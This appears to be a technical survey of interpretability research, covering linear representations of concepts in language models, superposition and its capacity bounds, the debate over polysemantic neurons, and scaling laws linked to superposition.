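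But the cosine depends on the coordinates. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every output vector γ with Aγ and every context vector λ with A^(−T)λ, where A^(−T) is the transpose of A's inverse. Every inner product λ·γ stays the same, and so do the probabilities and the loss. One choice of A moves the vectors for the four words to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Gender and language are then perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but the training objective doesn't favour these coordinates over the original ones.

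Park and colleagues choose the coordinates by a rule about meaning: concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property causal. To estimate one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept is independent of its value on another. This leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)^(−1) v,

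where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. In the toy model, Cov(γ)^(−1) turns the gender direction (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −1), the steering vector. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product always links the two in this way, provided that there are enough independent concepts to span the space. Their assumption leaves one scale factor per dimension undetermined, and they set all of these to 1 for convenience.

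"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts are represented as directions in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using word pairs for 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male–female direction did not. Adding enough of the male–female steering vector to the representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

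Ordinary cosines worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, perhaps because training happened to produce convenient coordinates, but they failed to capture meaning in Gemma-2B. Park et al.'s follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the definition to concepts without an opposite, such as being about an animal, and tested it on more than 900 of them.

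*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges both papers, arguing that the perpendicular directions they report appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Lee and colleagues note that multiplying by the inverse covariance, which evens out the spread of the vectors, can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. Near-zero inner products are therefore weak evidence that the model represents two concepts separately. The steering results are better evidence because those experiments could have failed.

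### What a testable version has to specify

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that claims about directions can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Similarly, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, and the ideal gas law holds only on a temperature scale with the right zero. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, and its action is what they do to the vectors. Yao and colleagues want any claim about a representation to specify which changes of coordinates merely redescribe it, what kind of object stands for the feature, what procedure finds that object, and what the claim asserts about it. Fewer quantities keep their meaning as one allows more changes of coordinates.

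| Allowed changes of coordinates | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| any invertible linear map, plus a shift | subspaces, their dimensions and their intersections |
| rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | also angles and cosines |
| rotations, reflections and shifts | also lengths and distances |

Under the map A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w becomes A^(−T)w. A computer stores both as lists of m numbers, so researchers often compare them or substitute one for the other, which makes sense only after they have chosen an inner product. Even a single vector can be used in two ways. Arditi and colleagues (2024) estimated a direction for a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests from a difference between average activations. They added this vector to the activations, an operation that depends on its length, and separately removed the activations' component along it,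 which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues consider each operation valid but think the joint conclusion is stronger than either supports.

The architecture also limits the choice. Attention compares query vectors with key vectors by inner products, so multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every output unchanged. This can change the cosine between two keys, so the cosine isn't determined by the function the model computes. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses these cosines to decide which keys to delete, so it could delete different keys in two models that compute the same function.

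Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of parameters, whose angles are facts about that network. They reply that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the angles stay the same across training runs. This applies to anyone who proposes a law about angles, since a law has to hold for more than one trained network.

Lee and colleagues define a linear representation relative to a given model, layer and set of inputs. A feature has one only if a linear probe can read it with an error below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses what the probe reads is a separate claim that only an intervention can test. The result can also depend on exactly how the feature is defined. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62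 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent.

### Explanations from the loss and from the data

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why training would turn concepts into directions. It treats a text as a set of yes-or-no concepts. The context determines some of them, and the next word determines the rest. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender to the next word. From this model, the paper derives parallel directions in two ways.

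Suppose that, in contexts that leave gender open, the model has learned the same odds of male against female for every word pair. The log-odds for each pair are the inner product of λ with that pair's difference vector, so the difference vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to λ for all these contexts. This equal-odds assumption resembles the ratio condition for word vectors and is similarly demanding, although it holds automatically when the concepts are independent.

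Contexts that settle gender lead to parallel directions without that condition. When the text makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent keeps widening the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king". This is equivalent to separating two classes of points with an exponential loss, where gradient descent is known to turn towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. The difference vector for every male–female pair has to separate the same two classes of contexts, so all these vectors turn towards the same direction. The proof covers a simplified loss for one concept, in the limit of infinite training. If the context vectors are also trained, the proof assumes that all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, which is nearly true of high-dimensional random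 vectors.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues found the predicted alignment between contexts and words, but it was much weaker. They attribute this to the complexity of natural language and the possibility that some concepts need more than one dimension.

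Identifiability theory is the study of when the data and the training objective determine what a network must represent. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024. The theorem concerns a classifier that computes a representation f(g(z)) from an image g(z), where g is the complicated process that produces the image from hidden variables z, such as which objects are in a scene. If the classifier reaches the lowest possible loss, f undoes the nonlinear part of g, so f(g(z)) is a linear function of z even though f and g are each highly nonlinear.

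The theorem assumes that:

- the hidden variables lie on a sphere and cluster by class;
- the network finds the best possible solution;
- the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are hidden variables.

The last assumption conflicts with the belief that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The theorem also recovers the variables only up to a linear map, so it does not determine angles, and the ambiguity that Park and colleagues identified remains. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related result from 2024 about models that match one another in the probability they assign to each text. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all of these models or in none.

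Klindt and colleagues also tested additivity directly. In an image model, the representation of an elephant plus that of a pink ball came close to the representation of a picture containing both. The effect was statistically significant over ten examples, whereas adding the pixels showed no such effect. But blue + triangle + red + square is the same vector whichever shape is blue, so a model that can tell which shape is blue needs more than added directions.

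The proofs for language models by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues are also limited to the final layer, but Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering usually work best in the middle of the network. In one broad comparison, the best layer was the 15th of 28. Several of the nonlinear representations in their survey, by contrast, come from the last layer. Nobody has yet explained this pattern, so the proofs don't account for most of the evidence.

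### How often a fact has to appear in training

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the conditions under which language models represent facts linearly. They studied about two dozen relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For each relation they fitted one linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, from the model's mid-layer representation s of the subject ("Miles Davis") to its final representation o of the object ("trumpet"). They estimated W and b by averaging linear approximations of the model around eight examples. They then used the map to edit the subject's representation and counted how often the model switched to another subject's answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar". They considered a relation almost perfectly linear when these edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the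 time.

Success depended strongly on how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59) were weaker. Relations consistently passed the 90 per cent mark once their pairs had co-occurred, on average, about this many times:

| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences |
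|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,000 |

The threshold did not depend on the stage of training. Relations that had passed it after 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of OLMo-7B's training, were already very likely to have good linear maps. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

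A model can also recall a fact without such a map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but the edits worked in only 44 per cent of cases. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. How the model recalls these pairs is unknown.

The pattern supports some prediction across models. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo to estimate, from the quality of the linear maps, how often an object's name appeared in the training data. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42 per cent of estimates based on GPT-J's output probabilities. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the advantage was smaller, at 49 per cent against 41. Some errors were large, such as for Princess Diana, whose true count was 27,094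 but whose estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

This result comes closest to stating when the hypothesis holds, but it is only a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered data. With word vectors, analogies still worked after researchers deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, so direct co-occurrence was not the cause there. The co-occurrence counts in language models may likewise reflect something else, such as how much text covers the subject and the object separately or the topic as a whole. Retraining a language model without the text where the pairs co-occur would settle whether co-occurrence is the cause.

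### Circles and onions

Some features need more than one dimension, however common they are. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped sparse-autoencoder latents that pointed in similar directions and examined the shape each group formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months. A single direction cannot replace a circle, because most positions along a line correspond to two different points on the circle. The circular shape may come from the statistics of text.

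Any two-dimensional shape could be two ordinary features side by side, so Engels and colleagues defined when it counts as a single feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and dog breeds into mutually exclusive ones, since a dog usually has only one breed. The circle of days was less reducible than typical groups of features. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also rely partly on the circle to calculate which day comes a given number of days after another, since editing it changed their answers.

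Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a feature that depends on magnitude instead of direction. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep updating a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. In the smallest networks, each symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines how strongly the network adds it to the vector. Similarly, the number 537 holds three digits at three scales on one number line, and adding 10 changes the 3 to a 4. Csordás and colleagues call these representations onions because peeling off the layers of magnitude one by one reveals each symbol's position. The representations are nonlinear because any direction cuts across several layers at once.

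They tested each account by editing the vector to change chosen symbols and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence. The table gives the percentage of successful edits for each width.

| Account of the stored sequence | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| a subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
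| an onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Networks of every width learned the task almost perfectly, but separate subspaces appeared only in networks wide enough to hold them. The narrower ones found another solution. This is evidence against the strong hypothesis for networks in general, but it is less clear how far it applies to language models. Most language models are transformers, which repeatedly rescale their representations to a standard length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this rescaling encourages them to use directions, though it would not remove differences in scale within a single vector.

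### Whether larger subspaces save the hypothesis

The circles fit the hypothesis if a feature can occupy a plane or another subspace instead of a line, and Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in this sense. But without a limit on dimension the hypothesis is empty, because the full m-dimensional space is also a subspace and contains every feature. The idea that a representation is a sum of features has the same problem, since any vector is the sum of its components along the m coordinate axes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore limits how many directions each input can use. It formalises the hypothesis as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the directions and at most K of the strengths in z(x) are non-zero for any input, so a smaller K makes the hypothesis more restrictive.

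Engels and colleagues propose a version with similar limits, in which a representation is a sum of a few active features from a much longer list. Each feature is irreducible and low-dimensional, and the features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. If this is right, erasing a feature's subspace should erase the information about that feature. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested this kind of prediction and found that erasing one subspace removed most of the information about whether a verb was singular or plural. The prediction fails for the narrowest recurrent networks, which have no separate subspace for each position. The revised hypothesis is therefore testable, and it is false for at least one kind of network.

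The revised claim predicts less than the original. If a feature is a line, adding more of one vector should give more of the concept. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single steering vector means "one day later". Researchers have to separately measure or explain the shape inside each subspace. For transformers, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* judges the strong claim almost certainly false, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

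In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the claim that a representation is a linear sum of features from the claim that a linear probe can recover each feature. The first claim does not imply the second when there are more features than dimensions, because the feature directions overlap and every probe also picks up some of the other features.

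## Superposition: storing more features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 dimensions needs superposition to store more than 4,096 features, because at most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that gradient descent produces superposition in very small networks, and mathematicians have since derived how many features a layer of a given width can hold. It is harder to establish how much large language models rely on it. In late 2026, researchers at two companies challenged the observation that single neurons respond to unrelated things, which superposition was meant to explain.

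### Two features in one dimension

The toy model receives a list x of v numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero most of the time. With probability p the feature is active, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m dimensions, where m is smaller than v, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

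Each column of W is the direction for one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of constants that training adjusts along with W. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Because the researchers invent the features, they know what the network should represent, which nobody knows for a language model.

Suppose two features share one dimension, with W = (1, −1), so that they point in opposite directions, and b = 0. The output is then wrong only when both features are active. If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the output is (0.8, 0). If only the second is active, with strength 0.6, then h is −0.6 and the output is (0, 0.6). Both outputs are correct. If both features are active at those strengths, h is 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both.

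The alternative is W = (1, 0), which reproduces the first feature perfectly and drops the second. The best the network can do for the dropped feature is to output its average every time. If the second feature has importance I and the first has importance 1, dropping the second costs I(p/3 − p²/4), while overlapping the two costs (1 + I)p²/6. With equal importance, the losses are:

| p | Drop one feature | Overlap both |
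|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |

For rare features, the loss from dropping one falls in proportion to p, but the loss from overlapping falls in proportion to p², because overlapping causes an error only when both features are active. Overlapping is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the threshold falls to 0.16, and above it the network drops the less important feature.

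At the threshold, the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1), and the curve of the lowest possible loss has a kink. Physicists call this a first-order change. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity and found similarly sharp boundaries. They use "phase change" loosely for any discontinuous change, though physicists usually reserve the term for infinitely large systems.

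Superposition does not occur in this network without the ReLU. When h is x₁ − x₂, a linear readout can explain at most half the variance of each feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that with a ReLU, this share approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer. In a purely linear network, the overlaps always add at least as much error as storing extra features removes, so the network stores only the m most important features.

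Larger toy networks behave the same way. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each. As the features became rarer, it started to overlap the less important ones, then gradually the most important ones too.

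### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study how the directions arrange themselves, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important and equally rare features to a network with 30 dimensions. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The sum counts how many features share the direction of feature i, including i itself. In a triangle of unit vectors, for example, each vector has an inner product of −1/2 with the other two, so the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 and D is 2/3. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each with its own shape:

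| D | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron: four features in three dimensions |
| 2/3 | triangle: three features in two dimensions |
| 1/2 | opposite pair: two features in one dimension |
| 2/5 | pentagon: five features in two dimensions |
| 3/8 | square antiprism: eight features in three dimensions |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. The two problems are related because, when only one feature is active and all the vectors have length 1, minimising the loss means spreading points over a sphere under a slightly unusual repulsive force. The network builds a high-dimensional arrangement from small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes don't interfere with each other. Opposite pairs work so well that they dominate over a wide range of sparsity.

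The shapes become distorted when features differ in frequency or are correlated. In a pentagon, making one feature more frequent pushes the other four away from it. If that feature instead becomes rare enough, the model drops it and the other four form two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together become perpendicular if there is room and otherwise lie side by side. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is partly specific to the toy model, and perfect pentagons seem unlikely among language features because these vary so much in frequency and correlation.

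### The Welch bound

A more general result sets a minimum on the overlap, whatever the features are and however the network was trained. For v unit vectors in m dimensions, with v greater than m, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

√[ (v − m) / (m(v − 1)) ].

This is the Welch bound. To prove it, we can put all the inner products in a v × v matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to v. At most m eigenvalues are non-zero, because the vectors have only m dimensions, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least v²/m. That sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the v ones on the diagonal and dividing by the v(v − 1) other entries gives an average squared overlap of at least (v − m)/(m(v − 1)), and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average.

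For 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is

√[ 45,904 / (4,096 × 49,999) ] ≈ 0.015,

which corresponds to an angle of about 89.1 degrees. Twelve features per dimension therefore require surprisingly little overlap. When v is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, here 1/64, and adding more features barely raises it.

Meeting the bound exactly requires an equiangular tight frame, a set of unit vectors that cover the space evenly and in which every pair overlaps by the same amount. The triangle is an example, since its vectors overlap by 1/2, the bound for three vectors in two dimensions. Random directions have a larger maximum overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, but among the 1.25 billion pairs that 50,000 directions form, the largest overlap would be about 0.1.

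### Storing a feature and reading it back

Features may be impossible to recover even when their overlaps are small. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the problem by storing red, green and blue as a triangle in two dimensions. A dark red made of one-third red then has the same vector as a salmon made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. If each colour may use at most two of the three, each vector stands for only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. A layer's capacity therefore depends on both the total number of features and the number k active on one input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* calls these the dictionary size and the description length.

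The required width also depends on how the features are read. A linear probe for one feature adds up its overlaps with all the other active features. Suppose that 64 other features are active at full strength and each overlaps with the probe by 1/64. If all the overlaps have the same sign, they add up to 1, so the probe's output is the same as if its own feature were present at full strength, even when it is absent. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel and the total is typically about √64/64, or 0.125. To keep the error below a fixed limit with k active features, the width has to grow as k² if the signs are all the same, but only as k if they are random.

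Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions avoids the first case. If linear probes must work for every combination of k active features out of v, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(v/k), and a width of order k²·log v is enough. The proof allows a feature's probe to differ from the direction that stores it. Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but two storage directions can be strongly correlated with each other. Giving the probe a bias and an activation function hardly helps. Even under this requirement, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width for a fixed k.

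Networks may not need a guarantee for every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if k of v features are active, the active set is fixed and the feature directions are random, a width of order k·log v is enough for linear reading to succeed with high probability. With 20 of 50,000 features active and no other noise, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 2,600 for a 99 per cent chance that every reading is within 0.5 of the true value. With 40 active, it gives about 5,200.

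Sparse optimization can handle every combination at a similar width, but it isn't linear. It chooses the list of strengths with the smallest total among all those that would produce the observed vector h. Results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantee that this works at a width of order k·log(v/k).

| Requirement | Width grows as | Growth when k rises from 20 to 40, with v = 50,000 |
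|---|---|---|
| linear probes, every combination | about k²·log v | 4 times |
| linear probes, most combinations | k·log v | 2 times |
| sparse optimization, every combination | k·log(v/k) | 1.8 times |

The gap between linear reading and sparse optimization may limit sparse autoencoders as a research tool. A standard sparse autoencoder reads all its latents in one linear step followed by a threshold, so Vompa argues that a transformer, which has many layers, could store features too densely for the autoencoder to recover. Storage that works for most combinations of features can still fail for some, and an attacker can search for those. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy networks, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small adversarial changes in the input. For some families of logical tasks, Shi and colleagues report that a network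 of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

### From partial to full representation

The capacity results show what is possible with some choice of directions. Two papers from 2026 connect these results to the toy model, which has a single ReLU step.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues simplify the task by making every feature either 0 or 1 and asking whether ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the active features. If the active features are random and the directions have low overlap and cover the space almost evenly, this works with high probability for up to about m/log v active features, where m is the width and v is the number of features. If it has to work for every possible set of active features, an equiangular tight frame can handle up to about √m. For a width of 4,096 and 50,000 features, these limits are about 380 and 64, leaving out constant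 factors. The matrices in the proofs resemble trained ones, with small overlaps of roughly equal size and a slightly negative b that removes the resulting noise.

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width m. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. One group had vectors of roughly normal length, and the other had vectors close to zero. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, until all of them were represented at a critical width. Superposition occurred both below and above this width, since the number of represented features always exceeded m.

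The explanation compares two costs. An unrepresented feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the width. A represented feature suffers interference from the other active features, and this shrinks as the width grows, because the average squared overlap in the Welch bound is close to 1/m. If E is the average number of active features, the costs become comparable at a width of about

m* ~ E·log(v/E),

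up to a constant factor. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the expression is about 265. This has the same form as the width that sparse optimization needs. It is also roughly where a single thresholding step stops working, so training appears to drop features at about the point where the network could no longer read them reliably.

Well below m*, the loss is proportional to E and depends only weakly on the width. Well above m*, it grows roughly as E² and falls in inverse proportion to the width. If some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first, m* rises, and the loss falls.

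Guo and colleagues describe the transition as continuous because the share of represented features rises smoothly to 100 per cent, whereas the two-feature model has a first-order jump. These findings are compatible because vector lengths in the large model still fall into two separate groups below m*. Each feature is therefore either represented or not, but one feature among thousands barely changes the overall share. The theory provides a derivation of superposition with explicit limits, and it predicts both m* and the loss of trained toy networks well. However, determining which side of the transition a language model is on would require knowing v and E, and there is no agreed way to count either.

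### Are neurons mixed after all?

Superposition became popular largely because it explained polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues reproduced these neurons by adding a ReLU to the compressed layer of the toy model, which made it meaningful to study that layer's neurons individually. With 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were common, and came to represent several as features became rarer. If language models work this way, researchers can't understand them by studying neurons one by one. They first have to separate the features with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

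In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. His team audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimated that about 90 per cent of these half-neurons have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used weaker tools on an older model and found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

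The essay also re-examines the image model InceptionV1, the source of the best-known examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent of them were after Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly interpretable too. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine cars with something unrelated. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a famous example in which a network seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now withdraws it because no later neuron uses that combination.

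The retraining experiment is the strongest part of this case because it changes the suspected cause and the mixed neurons disappear. The 90 per cent figure is weaker because it comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. A single job is especially hard to define if, as he proposes, many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron grows offshoots during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

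The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses tests that could more easily have failed. The researchers wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and had a second model predict from them whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were 95 per cent accurate, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the Qwen model's expert blocks (groups of neurons that the model selects separately for each token), the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

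The scope of the sparsity result is disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A computation that needs 286,000 neurons is hard to follow even if each one is easy to understand. The post doesn't test the claim that 90 per cent of half-neurons have a single function.

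In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. A researcher who looked only at the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic.

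This evidence undermines the claim that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which was the main observation superposition was supposed to explain. Features could still outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and whether the features can be read back, because mixed neurons can arise without any overlap. For example, if a layer of two neurons stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features even though the directions are perpendicular.

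Clean neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the same network. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 altogether, and each adds its own vector to a shared representation with only 4,096 dimensions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so we can reasonably treat these vectors as directions in one space. If just 5 per cent of the neurons had distinct meanings, there would be about 23,000 directions, more than five for each dimension, and by the Welch bound some of them would have to overlap. Many neurons may duplicate one another, and the count doesn't show that later layers can recover each meaning. Still, the case for superposition in the shared representation would grow stronger as more neurons were found to have distinct meanings.

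## How loss falls with model width, and what sets the exponent

If overlaps between feature directions cause errors, those errors should shrink as models get wider, at a rate set by geometry. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) turns this idea into a candidate law in which the part of a language model's loss that depends on its width m falls as 1/m. Such a law would connect superposition, which is hard to observe in language models, to loss, which is easy to measure. Researchers disagree about whether the exponent comes from how networks are built and trained or from the statistics of the text.

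The inverse-width law belongs to a group of formulas called neural scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models, datasets or training runs grow. A common form is

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the dataset become, because text is partly unpredictable. Chinchilla is a family of models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to find the best balance between N and D. A later reanalysis of its results puts α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37.

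The fitted exponent depends strongly on whether the fit includes the irreducible loss, L₀. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the losses of six Pythia language models with and without L₀, and leaving it out nearly halved the exponent. They expect that a published exponent of 0.07 for language is too low for the same reason.

### Unlearned features and overlapping features

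Liu, Liu and Gore started from the toy model of superposition, with v features and m dimensions. They made some features more common than others, often with the frequency p_i of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−a). They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature vectors at every training step, so the network represents only the most useful features. A reversed version pulls every vector towards length 1, so the network represents all of them.

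With weak superposition, the network ideally represents the m most common features and ignores the rest. An ignored feature costs its mean squared strength, here 4/3, whenever it is active, so

L ≈ (4/3)·(p_(m+1) + … + p_v).

If a is greater than 1 and v is much larger than m, we can replace the sum with an integral:

∫ from m to ∞ of i^(−a) di = m^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1).

The width exponent is therefore a − 1. Doubling the width halves the loss if a is 2, but reduces it by only 13 per cent if a is 1.2. At a = 1, the approximate value for words under Zipf's law, the sum is proportional to log(v/m), which isn't a power law. The losses of the trained networks closely matched the summed frequency of the features they failed to learn.

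With strong superposition, no feature is missing, and the loss comes from overlaps. If only feature j is active, the output for feature i picks up an unwanted contribution of about W_i·W_j, and the loss squares it. The Welch bound puts the squared overlap of well-spread vectors at about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m too. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 10,240 features with three very different frequency patterns:

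| How frequency falls with rank | Width exponent under strong superposition |
|---|---|
| exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| as a power law with a = 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

Weak superposition would ideally give an exponent of 0.2 on the power-law data, so loss on the same data can fall with width at very different rates depending on how the network stores the data.

The exponent stops being constant when feature frequencies fall very steeply. Once a, the exponent of the frequency decay, exceeds about 1.5, the loss exponent rises roughly as 2(a − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps small in a model of width m, so the rarest features crowd together. The total frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2 falls as m^(−2(a−1)), which gives the same exponent. This explanation is incomplete, because if these features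 add a second power law to the loss, the slower of the two should eventually dominate, but the measured exponent was always close to the faster one. Liu and colleagues present the rule as an observation and say they haven't solved the toy model.

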